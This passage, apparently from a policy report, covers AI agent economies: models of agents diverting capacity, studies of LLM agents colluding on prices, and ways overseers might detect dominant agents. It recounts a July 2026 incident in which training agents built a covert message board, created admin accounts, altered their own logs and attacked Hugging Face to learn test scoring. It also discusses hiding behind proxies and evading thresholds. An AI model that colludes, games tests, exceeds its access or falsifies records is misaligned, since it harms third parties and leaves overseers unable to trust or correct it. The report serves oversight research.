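Here *m* is the share of profit that firms expect to keep after any economy-wide loss. The second term is the agent's score on the unauthorised task. The weight ψ measures how much the agent cares about that score, and b₀ sets how quickly extra diversion stops adding to it. The agent diverts capacity until one more unit would cost it as much in expected profit as it adds to the score:

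m × γY/a = ψ/(b₀ + b)

*Y* is output and γ measures how strongly output depends on useful AI work. If agents everywhere divert more computing from useful work, less is left for that work and γY/a rises. Firms also want fewer workers at the old wage, so wages fall, and cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable. Pinter calls this price discipline. An agent with bad aims may still do most of its job, because neglecting the job becomes expensive.

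Diversion also raises the chance *q* of a common loss that hits every firm. Pinter cites the attack on Hugging Face as an example of how one firm's agents can harm others. If *X* is total diversion, ξ is how sensitive the risk is to it, and ρ is the share of income that survives a loss, then

q = 1 − e^(−ξX) and m = 1 − (1 − ρ)q

A coding agent that has passed its test keeps the credit, so the loss reduces profits but not the agent's score. As the risk grows, cheating becomes more attractive than useful work, which weakens price discipline.

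Pinter's main example has three equilibria, in which about 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity is diverted. At 3%, firms expect to keep about 86% of their income, so useful work is worthwhile. At 87%, scarcity has made an extra unit of useful computing about five times as valuable, but agents keep diverting because firms expect to keep only about 2% of their income. In both cases, the expectation leads to behaviour that makes it come true. The middle equilibrium is unstable, because a small change in expectations leads away from it. The agents have the same aims in all three cases, so testing them individually would not reveal which outcome to expect.

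This example assumes that a common loss destroys 99% of income. To find more plausible values, Pinter asked four AI models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, three times each to assess 10,000 hypothetical software firms over a year. All twelve sets of central values gave a single outcome, with 1% to 6.6% of capacity diverted and a 0.1% to 1.3% chance of a common loss.

This evidence is weak because the values are guesses by AI models, the kind of system whose behaviour is in question, and because the low diversion was mostly an input to the equations. Nearly all the answers directly estimated that agents would divert between 1% and 6.5% if there were no common risk, and the equations added at most 0.13 percentage points. The AI models also supplied 36 scenarios, two of which implied common-loss probabilities of about 68% and 83%.

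### One controller or many

In the analysis so far, every agent is too small to affect wages or the overall risk, so none is dominant. Pinter also considers a controller that directs the agents of many firms at once. This controller has a new reason to divert capacity, because useful AI work raises the wages its client firms pay, but also a new reason not to, because its own diversion makes a loss to those clients more likely.

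With *N* equal controllers, the expected profit from an extra unit of useful work is multiplied by

1 − ℓ/N + (1 − ℓ)ea/(γN)

where ℓ is labour's share of output and *e* is the proportional fall in *m* when diversion rises by one unit. Pinter does not report the figures below, but they follow from this equation and the first set of values that Claude supplied:

| Controllers | Capacity diverted |
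|---|---|
| Very many | 2% |
| Five | 8% |
| Two | 20% |
| One | 45% |

Competition helps a great deal here, although the size of the benefit depends on a fixed supply of labour that earns 60% of output. The result reverses in the example where a loss destroys 99% of income. A single controller would divert nothing, because it would bear the whole loss through its clients, while small rivals each ignore their own contribution to the risk. Competition therefore seems better at restraining ordinary misconduct than at preventing a shared catastrophe.

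Competition can also lead firms to install too much computing capacity. In another of Pinter's examples, they install 1 unit when about 0.86 would be best for people. Checking agents more carefully doesn't always help. If every firm does it, useful output and wages rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable and partly cancels the benefit. Moving some money from new capacity to checking works better.

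### When rivals stop competing

Competition can't restrain the strongest agents if they collude with their competitors. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello let two simple learning programs set prices against each other. The programs learned only from their own results but settled on prices above the competitive level. If one cut its price, the other retaliated, and then both returned to the high price. Lee also describes a study of German petrol stations, where profit margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

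Language models collude too, though some differences between them get in the way. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, ran simulated markets with agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. "Patient" agents had instructions to value future profits:

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent, one that wants only immediate profit | 10% |
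| One agent that sees its rival's past prices, one that doesn't | 7% |
| A patient agent and an older kind of learning program | 2% to 8% |
| A large and a small version of the model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The case most relevant to dominance is a large model paired with a smaller one. This pair took more than twice as long to settle on prices as two large models did, but the prices were almost the same. The larger model led on price and the smaller one learned to follow, so the gap in capability helped them coordinate.

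Keppo and colleagues also tested GPT-5-mini, which colluded more, with prices 57% above the competitive level. When they told it to avoid collusion, prices fell to 29% below that level. But a written ban did little to reduce collusion in the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, which included the same model, so whether such an instruction works may depend on the market.

Using models from different companies doesn't reliably prevent collusion. Lee put cheap models from four providers in charge of four competing sellers and ran each combination 20 times. When Claude ran all four sellers, they captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, compared with 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. Two Claude sellers and two Gemini sellers together captured 92%. With one seller from each provider, the figure was 2%, but mixed markets as a whole were not significantly less collusive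 than those using a single model. GPT sellers often drifted to prices so high that they lost customers and profit.

### When people set their own prices

People could challenge a cartel by switching off their own agents and setting prices themselves. In *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025) analyze this in a simple market where *N* sellers offer identical goods that cost nothing to make, and the cheapest seller in each round wins all the customers. Prices run from 0 to 1. Ordinary competition would push the price close to 0, but AI agents can hold it at 1 by threatening to retaliate against anyone who undercuts them.

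A person who takes over from one agent follows a "no-regret" strategy, which means that over many rounds they earn almost as much as the best single fixed price would have earned. They can do this by learning from experience, without outwitting the agents. If the seller's profit was at or below the median beforehand, the price falls to roughly

(1 + ln N)/N

That is about 0.33 with ten sellers and 0.06 with a hundred, though the exact limit for a median seller can be higher by a constant factor.

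The agents' own threats make the price fall. Ten agents that share the market at a price of 1 earn 0.1 each per round, and the cartel holds only if leaving it would earn no more than that. So suppose they threaten to charge 0.1 if anyone undercuts them. A person who undercuts them triggers the threat, then learns to charge just under 0.1 and wins every sale. Customers now pay about a tenth of the old price. Random threats can keep the average price higher, but only up to the limit above.

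If *M* people do this at once, and *M* is at least two, the price can't stay above about

M/e^(M − 1)

This gives 0.74 for two people, 0.41 for three and 0.09 for five, regardless of how many agents remain. A few people could break a large cartel without any legal power over it. Collina and colleagues also cite laboratory experiments in which wider use of pricing agents led to higher prices.

The result for one person is fragile. The price can stay close to 1 if that person takes over the most profitable seller, or if the agents notice the takeover and adjust their strategies, since they no longer have to carry out their old threats. Today's agents may well be able to notice and adjust. However, the limit for several people holds whatever the agents do, so five people might succeed even when one person would fail.

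All this assumes that customers always choose the cheapest seller, and that people can keep adjusting their prices for many rounds and have something to sell. An agent that controlled their supplies could shut them out before they lowered the price.

### Strong agents against weak ones

A dominant agent may be able to profit without a cartel by bargaining better. In Anthropic's market for employees' belongings, an Opus seller charged a Haiku buyer $24.18 on average, against $18.63 when both sides used Opus. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. A reseller with Opus could gain both when buying and when selling. If the price gaps Anthropic measured for buying and selling both held, the reseller would gain about $5 on an item with an average price of $20.

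Of the 28 people represented by Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. People who don't notice a disadvantage have little reason to switch agents, so competition may not correct it. Agents told to bargain aggressively also did not get significantly better prices once Anthropic accounted for their owners' higher asking prices.

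Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found bigger differences in 9,840 simulated negotiations among nine models. A buyer who knew how much demand to expect bargained over quantity and price with a seller who didn't. When a stronger and a weaker model from the same provider swapped roles, the split of the gains moved by about 17 percentage points. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6%, and the strongest group in none.

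More capable agents did not always get a larger share of the gains. Alibaba's best Qwen model kept only 27% when it sold to other companies' best models, while Google's Gemini kept 48%. The patience levels written into the agents' instructions, which both sides knew, accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that Liang and Xu could explain. The owner of a weaker agent may therefore be able to make up some of the difference with better settings, even if telling it to be aggressive has no effect.

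It also matters whether the stronger agent is buying or selling. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine older models haggle over real products such as cars and electronics. Changing the seller's model moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points against the weakest buyer, while changing the buyer's model moved it by only 2.6 points against the weakest seller. If newer models behave similarly, a leading agent that sells to everyone is more worrying than one that buys from everyone.

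Only Anthropic asked real owners whether they had noticed a difference. None of the three experiments let winners reinvest their gains, so they measured the advantage in a deal but not how fast a lead grows.

### When rivals depend on the leader

The agent that leads a market doesn't always earn the most. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini opened with the highest price and kept prices high, but its rivals charged a few cents less and took more customers. DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Competition restrained Gemini because its rivals could sell without its help.

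A leader that supplies its rivals is in a much stronger position. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a simulation in which Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer so it could control the competitor's supplies and dictate its prices. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for the older Opus 4.8. Andon Labs suggests the difference may be partly because Fable 5 interacted with other agents much more.

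The more ruthless agent didn't always win, though. In a July contest, Claude Opus 5 also tried to become a wholesaler and broke 11 agreements, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two, according to Vending Times. But Sol finished slightly ahead, with about $7,400 to Opus 5's $7,000, according to the Japanese site TechFeed.

Customers' agents can also help a leading seller stay ahead. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) compares simulated markets for expert services with an earlier experiment on people. The AI customers concentrated their business on far fewer sellers than the human customers did. If millions of customers use copies of the same model, a new seller that the model overlooks may struggle to find any buyers, even with a better offer.

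Competition works best when there are several independent sellers, customers can easily switch, and rivals don't need the leader's permission or supplies. Competition authorities can protect some of these conditions by blocking mergers or stopping sellers from sharing price data. But adding sellers won't help much if they all rent their computing power from the leader, because the leader can raise their costs whenever they undercut it.

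## Can overseers tell which agents are becoming dominant?

A competition authority can't protect a leader's rivals unless it knows who the leader is. This is usually easy with companies, because they publish accounts and have registered owners. An AI agent may have neither, and customers may already depend on it by the time its lead is obvious.

### What to measure

The simplest measure is a competitor's share of the market's money or computing power. Economists often combine everyone's shares into the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared percentages:

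HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared percentage market shares, is close to 0 when there are many tiny competitors and 10,000 when there is only one. For five agents with 20% each, the index is 5 × 20² = 2,000. If one company controls three of them, it has 60%, and the index rises to 60² + 20² + 20² = 4,400. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

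The error is worse when the agents are small. A hundred agents with 1% each score only 100, which looks like healthy competition, but if one company controls sixty of them, the true score is 3,640.

An agent can also have power that doesn't appear in its holdings. One with 2% of the money might pass on 70% of the orders, so nobody could trade much without it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest mapping which agents deal with which, to find the ones that many others rely on. They would borrow methods that sociologists use to find powerful people in social networks, and add information about each agent's tools and resources.

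Win rates can reveal an agent's advantage before the agent gains a large share of the ecosystem. Suppose an agent wins 55% of its contests, when an evenly matched agent would win 50%. By the usual statistical standard, an overseer needs about 780 contests for an 80% chance of distinguishing this from luck. A busy agent might complete that many within minutes. But if its owner splits them among twenty names, each name has only 39 contests, and probably none of the records will look unusual.

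Finally, overseers can watch for sudden jumps in what a group of agents can do. Tomašev and colleagues would track the hardest tasks that any group can complete and how often new partnerships produce new abilities. They would follow trends as well as fixed thresholds, because a group's abilities may grow gradually. Tests of single agents are a poor substitute. METR found that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face reached milestones together that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it had run for a long time.

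### Identifiers and logs

An overseer has to know which agents belong together to add up their shares correctly. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) assesses three ways to find out who is using agents and for what: identifiers that show which agent is involved in an exchange, logs of what agents have done, and real-time monitoring.

Tomašev and colleagues describe strict identification and record-keeping rules for agent marketplaces. Before it could trade, each agent would need an unforgeable identifier tied to its owner's verified legal identity. Any agent it helped create would need one too. The marketplace would record transactions and decisions in a log where each entry is mathematically linked to the one before, so anyone could detect later changes.

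With this system, an overseer could group the five agents by owner and get the score of 4,400. But the legal owner isn't always the person in control. Someone could set up three companies to register an agent each, or pay three strangers to do it, and the overseer would again get a score of 2,000.

Copies cause a similar problem. Chan and colleagues point out that there are no methods for determining when one agent has created another. If an agent starts a copy through a different company's service, the copy may look like a new customer. The company running an agent can usually see everything it does, but an outside service sees only the requests it receives. Gardhouse and colleagues note that Europe's AI rules rely on intermittent oversight, which doesn't equip regulators to watch agents that act continuously.

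A newer proposal starts from an agent's behaviour and works back to its owner. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, rely on the fact that most capable agents use a model hosted by an AI company, which logs every request under a customer's account. It works in three steps:

1. An authorised investigator puts a distinctive signal, such as an unusual reference code, in something the agent will read.
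2. The agent passes the text to its model, so the signal ends up in the AI company's logs.
3. The investigator tells the company what to search for and roughly when the agent read it, and the company finds the account.

The method worked almost perfectly in tests where the agent's operator wasn't trying to hide. An operator who is trying to hide could filter out odd codes, so Chocron and colleagues also build signals from the meaning of the text, which the agent can't discard without doing its task worse. The method doesn't cover agents whose underlying model runs on their owner's computers, and it depends on the AI company being honest.

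The tracing method could also help overseers spot dominance, by showing that three supposedly independent sellers use the same account. However, the researchers designed it to trace harm. To use it for this purpose, AI companies would have to accept a large market share as a good enough reason to search their customers' records, and many customers would object.

### Groups that act as one

When ownership records don't help, an overseer can look for agents that behave as a unit. Tomašev and colleagues suggest searching transactions for money that moves in circles, or for clusters of supposedly independent agents that fix prices. They also suggest looking for small groups whose members exchange a lot of information and stay together over time.

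Tracing payments and messages between agents would catch some owners who hide behind proxies, because the proxies still have to send their profits somewhere. It would be less effective against sellers that keep prices high only by watching each other, since there may be no payments or messages between them. It would also have trouble with short-lived agents. If an owner deletes an agent every evening and starts a copy under a new name every morning, a month of steady growth looks like thirty small, unrelated agents.

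There would also be false alarms. For example, a car maker's agents and those of its regular suppliers would form a tight, lasting group and trade heavily with one another for legitimate reasons.

### The July 2026 incident

The attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence on how well this works in practice. OpenAI owned the agents and most of the computers they used, so it could see far more than a regulator could, but it still took over two months to understand what was going on.

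According to OpenAI's August technical report, an agent in training left a note in a shared software store on 12 May, asking other agents for a file it needed. Other agents found notes like this and added their own. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents taking a hacking test and using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

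On 4 July the store broke down under the agents' traffic. Responders took it offline and replaced it after discovering that agents had gained administrator control of it. But the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't realise there was a message board or why it mattered, and testing resumed on 7 July.

The next day, agents set up a new board. By 13 July, METR counted over 70,000 messages and files from the board's roughly 1,200 participants. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they were looking for another way to get a passing score. On 11 July, agents began breaking into Hugging Face's systems, mainly to find clues about how the test was scored. About 700 took part, including more than 90% of the 533 agents that were already on the board.

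Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of AI and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, says the company used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the work, so it switched to an open model on its own machines. Even with this detailed record, the company didn't know whose agents had attacked it or which model they ran on. The agents' behaviour was not obviously hostile either. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's later technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent was fairly cautious and "wasn't trying to break things".

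On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, another alert led OpenAI to investigate agents that were attacking its own systems, though there was no sign yet of a connection to the Hugging Face attack. On 20 July it found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored with a third company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those logins, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident, four days after Hugging Face's disclosure and a week after it had stopped the attack.

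OpenAI (2026) announced the connection on 21 July. Perez notes that the first account described a single system straying from its test, and that the August reports replaced it with an account of hundreds of agents working together.

Market shares would have been useless for spotting this group. No single agent stood out among tens of thousands, and grouping the agents by owner would only have shown that they all belonged to OpenAI. A map of which agents were in contact would have been much better, since these agents weren't supposed to be in contact. But agents in a marketplace have to communicate, so an overseer there would need to pick out the worrying links from millions of ordinary ones.

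Identifiers would have helped Hugging Face most, because it could have called OpenAI on the first day. But the agents got in with other people's login details, and agents that do that are unlikely to show their own identifiers. Identification was weak inside OpenAI too. Many agents shared a login for the software store, and responders later removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created for themselves.

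The logs had gaps as well. METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had made the record show something other than what they did. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI reports that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding. The linked log that Tomašev and colleagues propose wouldn't fully solve this problem, because it protects entries from later changes even if they were false when written.

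OpenAI has since expanded its use of AI monitors that read agents' reasoning. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, though the company made this assessment after learning what to look for. Someone must also take a warning seriously enough to act on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI both missed signals and failed to act on them, and the alert on 27 June came two weeks before the breach.

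### Secret thresholds

An overseer could avoid some of these misjudgements by deciding in advance what level of activity calls for a closer look. But agents that know the threshold can stay just below it, for example by spreading out their transactions. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the thresholds secret and changing them, much as financial auditors don't tell a company exactly what they will check.

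Suppose a marketplace reviews any owner with more than 20% of its computing power. An owner that stays at 19.9% will never face a review. If the marketplace instead picks a new secret threshold each month, with every value from 15% to 25% equally likely, the same owner has a 49% chance of a review in any month and a 98% chance of at least one review over six months.

The burden falls on firms that aren't trying to avoid review. A firm with a steady 16% share has a 10% chance of a review each month, which means a 72% chance of at least one over a year. A firm with 18% might be reviewed in March, while a bigger one with 22% isn't reviewed in April. Neither can plan around the rule, and neither can tell whether the overseer picked the threshold fairly or chose it to catch a particular firm.

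The marketplace could reduce this unfairness by publishing the range, having an outsider draw the number, and revealing it after the month ends. It would also help if crossing the threshold led only to an inspection, with any levy or cap depending on what the inspectors found.

Keeping thresholds secret also gives agents a reason to try to discover them. OpenAI's agents didn't know exactly how their test was scored, and wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. Their attempts to learn more led them to attack another company. An overseer with secret thresholds should expect agents to probe its systems, and would need to secure them against such attempts.

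### Why most alerts would be false

Even an excellent monitor will produce mostly false alarms if dangerous agents are rare. Suppose 1 agent in 1,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 99% of the dangerous ones but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. Among 100,000 agents, the results would be:

| | Dangerous agents | Harmless agents |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 99,900 |
| Flagged | 99 | 999 |

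Only 99 of the 1,098 alerts, about 9%, are correct. Reviewing them all at an hour each would take one person about 27 working weeks, and after so many false alarms, that person might dismiss a real warning.

The monitor is still useful, because a flagged agent is about 90 times as likely to be dangerous as one picked at random. A second, equally accurate check on the flagged agents would leave about 98 dangerous ones and 10 harmless ones, so 91% of the remaining alerts would be correct. The 91% figure assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. It also assumes that a monitor can be 99% accurate, which is doubtful if the agents are more capable than the monitor.

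Overseers could also concentrate on the agents most likely to cause trouble. OpenAI found that 22% of the tasks in its hacking test had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. If dangerous agents were clustered to the same degree, a monitor that watched only the 22% where they clustered would be right in about 30% of its alerts, but would miss the 7% of dangerous agents elsewhere.

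An overseer concerned only with dominance has an easier job, because few owners can be close to the top at once. It could inspect the ten largest owners every month without waiting for an alert. But it would need to know what each owner actually controls, because one that had split its holdings among enough proxies wouldn't be on the list.

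## Can people intervene fast enough?

A monthly inspection of the largest owners would be far too slow for some leaders. In the growth model from the first section, an agent that starts with a 20% share and has a 5-point hourly growth advantage holds about 73% by the end of a 48-hour review. Its holdings go from 0.25 times everyone else's to 0.25 × e^2.4, or about 2.76 times, and 2.76 / 3.76 is 0.73. To return the leader to 20%, the overseer would have to destroy about 91% of its holdings.

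Two days would be fast for most regulators, but a leader with an advantage of 5 points a week would reach only 20.2% in that time.

### Where the time goes

The delay has four stages. Detection ends when someone notices that something is wrong, and diagnosis ends when they know what is causing it. Decision ends when someone with authority chooses a limit. The limit then takes time to have an effect, for instance because it has to reach every copy of the agent. With invented but plausible times, the 48 hours might look like this:

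| Stage | Hours | Leader's share at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 6 | 25% |
| Diagnosis | 24 | 53% |
| Decision | 12 | 67% |
| Effect | 6 | 73% |

The leader's final share depends only on the total time the four stages take, so an overseer should save time wherever that is easiest. To keep the leader below 25%, all four stages would have to fit into about 5 hours and 45 minutes. Diagnosis is often the best stage to cut, because people can stop something before they understand it. Hugging Face, for example, cut off its attackers in July 2026 a week before it learned whose agents they were.

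Finance is the best-documented case of fast automated competition, and Tomašev and colleagues use it as a warning for agent economies. The analogy is limited because the trading programs of the early 2010s were much simpler than today's agents and traded through exchanges that could pause everyone at once. Most of the evidence also concerns crashes, which differ from dominance in ways that matter below.

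### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a software error cost the American broker Knight Capital more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), shows that Knight lost time at every stage.

A technician had put new software on seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market, but missed the eighth. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A later change had disabled the code's check for whether an order was complete, so when the market opened, the server kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

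Knight could have detected the problem before trading began. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account. They couldn't quickly work out why, because the account combined positions from several sources.

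Knight was also slow to decide whether to disconnect the faulty system, because it had no guidance on when to do so. Its technicians tried to fix the software while it kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated the old code there too and made the problem worse.

The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could block orders. If the unwanted position grew steadily, it passed that limit within the first second. Knight also briefly dominated trading in 37 stocks by accident, making more than half of all trades in each while the price moved by more than 10%.

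### The five-second pause

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 involved thousands of accounts at many firms. According to *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the market was already down when prices dropped more than 5% further within minutes, shortly after 2:30 p.m. They recovered about as quickly. Around one security in seven fell even further, and some traded for one cent.

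The recovery began in E-mini futures, contracts that follow the S&P 500 share index. Between 2:32 and 2:45, one fund manager's program sold about 35,000 of them, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Many traders had also left stop-loss orders, which sell automatically if the price falls to a set level. At 2:45:28, the exchange's software detected that the next trades would set off a chain of these orders and paused trading for five seconds. The exchange's operator, CME Group, reports that the price then rose more than 40 points in three minutes, from about 1,056 to 1,097. The fund manager's program was still selling as the price rose.

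No person could have gone through all four stages in five seconds. The software worked because it skipped diagnosis. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the regulators' full findings to 30 September, nearly five months after the crash.

After the pause, the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but far fewer orders than before were waiting in the market, according to FIA's *CFTC and SEC hold first meeting joint advisory committee*. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the regulators' advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds might be too short after major news.

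A short pause would do much less to limit a dominant agent than to stop a market panic. A panic can end during a pause because buyers have time to come back, but a dominant agent would still have its advantage after a five-second pause and would lose only five seconds of growth. The pause would mainly be useful for giving people time to choose a longer-lasting limit.

### Do circuit breakers calm markets?

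Longer halts have had mixed results. Economists worry about a "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell before an expected halt and thereby trigger it.

China had the worst experience with circuit breakers. From the start of 2016, a 5% move in a leading share index paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended it for the day. The breaker shut the market on 4 January, its first day in use, and again on 7 January, when trading ended 33 minutes after the opening, according to the CFA Institute (2016). The regulator suspended the rule that evening and said it had amplified volatility. According to BOFIT's *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), the same thresholds would have stopped trading 20 times the previous summer. But a ban on share sales by large investors was also about to expire, so prices might have fallen even without the breaker.

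Several studies support the regulator's view. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (Wong, Kong and Li, 2020) found a magnet effect in the Chinese data. *Unintended consequences of market wide circuit breakers in China* (Kim, Suardi and Zhao) found that the halts made share prices slower to reflect what the shares were worth. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which prices become increasingly volatile as a halt approaches, and the paper's data agree with it. In that model, a breaker can still do more good than harm if much of the trading is irrational speculation.

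However, Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, found no magnet effect in 3,271 short interruptions on two European trading venues. Trading slowed as prices neared the threshold, whether or not the venue had disclosed it.

In March 2020, falls in the S&P 500 triggered 15-minute halts in all US share trading on four days. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concludes that the halts appear to have calmed the market without causing harm. Exchanges and trading firms produced the report, so they were judging their own system. The halts didn't stop prices from falling, and the index closed 12% down on one of the four days. Research by the exchanges' trade body, the World Federation of Exchanges, found that traders held back just before the halts, which is evidence against a "magnet effect" of traders rushing to sell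 as a halt approaches.

The spacing of the thresholds may explain much of the difference. In China, only 2 percentage points separated a short halt from a market closure, so anyone who waited risked being unable to sell until the next day. In the US, the gap was 13 points, from the first halt at a 7% fall to the market closure at 20%. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests triggering halts when prices become too volatile instead of when they reach a particular level.

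An agent marketplace could make China's mistake. If it froze any agent for a month once its share reached 25%, an agent with 24% would have a strong reason to buy a month's computing power before the freeze. Starting with a brief limit at a much lower share would give the agent less reason to rush.

### The Bank of England's position in 2026

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in her speech *Agents of change* (30 June 2026) that the Bank's rules were not written with autonomous AI agents in mind. She also said that having "a human in the loop for all agent actions" was unlikely to be realistic.

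A person who spends 30 seconds on each action can check 120 an hour. An agent that takes ten actions a second takes 36,000 an hour, so checking them all would require 300 reviewers working without a break.

Seers (2026) of Reuters described the speech as a potential shift, because the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough. Members of Parliament had accused the Bank of waiting to see what would happen. Breeden had denied this in an April letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026).

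Trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk jobs such as research, but Breeden thinks this could change quickly. The main worry is herding, where many agents respond to the same event in the same way and make a fall in prices worse. The Bank is studying this with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language models manage investments alongside managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers want to know when the language models start making the same choices.

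They are also exploring remedies, including market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches and agent goals that take account of public policy. The project was still under way in June. It is about financial stability, but its results could also help address dominance by groups of agents that share a model.

### Three ways to make up for slow overseers

If people can't review every action, they can set automatic limits in advance, slow the agents down, or make it possible to undo what agents have done. In the growth model, these would have the following effects during a 48-hour review:

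| Remedy | Leader's share after 48 hours |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| Automatic charge that cancels the advantage at a 25% share | 25% |
| All agents slowed to a tenth of their speed | 24% |
| All payments held for 48 hours | 46%, or 20% if the overseer cancels the held payments |

### Automatic limits

The automatic charge holds the leader at 25% however long the review takes. But until somebody has looked into it, the marketplace charges a leader that is better at its job in the same way as one that cheats. That is a good reason to make the automatic step mild and leave severe ones to people, as in the tiered breakers that Tomašev and colleagues propose.

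The speed of an intervention also depends on its slowest step. During the US trading halts of March 2020, share trading stopped automatically, but CME staff had to stop related futures by hand after hearing the news on a conference call. This took about a minute each time, and traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts in the meantime. Automatic limits can also act on incomplete data. On 16 March, the circuit breaker tripped one second after the market opened, before most shares in the index had completed their opening auctions.

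Practice may help. Shares reopened fastest after the fourth halt, and the MWCB Working Group thinks experience may be one reason. It recommends that the most important trading firms take part in a test at least once a year.

A fast automatic response can also spread a shock. Many trading firms had their own automatic pauses at the time of the flash crash, according to the final official report quoted in Benzinga's *SEC report lessons learned from the flash crash*. Each pause protected the firm that used it, but when many firms stop buying at once, prices fall further for everyone else. Stop-loss orders have a similar problem, since each automatic sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next.

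The New York Stock Exchange also slowed trading in some shares that afternoon to let more buyers arrive. Some people told the regulators that this made matters worse, because impatient sellers sent their orders to other exchanges where there were few buyers. Others thought the slowdown had helped, and the preliminary report left the question open.

Agents could spread a shock in the same way. Suppose four suppliers have 32%, 27%, 21% and 20% of all orders, and a breaker freezes any supplier with more than 30%. It freezes the first, whose customers' agents switch to the other three within seconds. If those customers' orders are split in proportion to the other suppliers' sizes, the remaining shares become about 40%, 31% and 29%. The breaker then freezes the two largest, which leaves the last supplier with every order, and it is frozen too. The marketplace could avoid this by stopping the leader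 from taking new customers while letting it serve existing ones.

### Slowing agents down

Slowing every agent would give people more time without requiring them to identify a leader. If growth depends on how often agents act, cutting their speed to a tenth shrinks a 5-point advantage in hourly growth to half a point, whereas a flat tax leaves the gap unchanged.

In 2019, DeepMind limited AlphaStar, a program that played the strategy game StarCraft II, to 22 actions in any five seconds so that it couldn't win just by clicking faster than a person. AlphaStar still ranked above 99.8% of human players. DeepMind set the limit for fairness rather than oversight, but the result suggests that a slower agent can keep an advantage that comes from better decisions. In a market, the 5-point gap might therefore shrink by less than assumed in the model.

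The main drawback of a speed limit is that it also slows useful work, including defensive work such as Hugging Face's analysis of the July attack. Owners could also evade a limit on each agent by running ten slow agents instead of one fast one, so the limit would have to apply to each owner.

Commercial pressure would also discourage slowing agents down. Tomašev and colleagues expect people to want their agents to bargain faster and faster to get the best deal, much as trading firms compete on speed. If only one marketplace slowed its agents, it might lose customers, just as the New York exchange may have lost orders.

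### Making actions reversible

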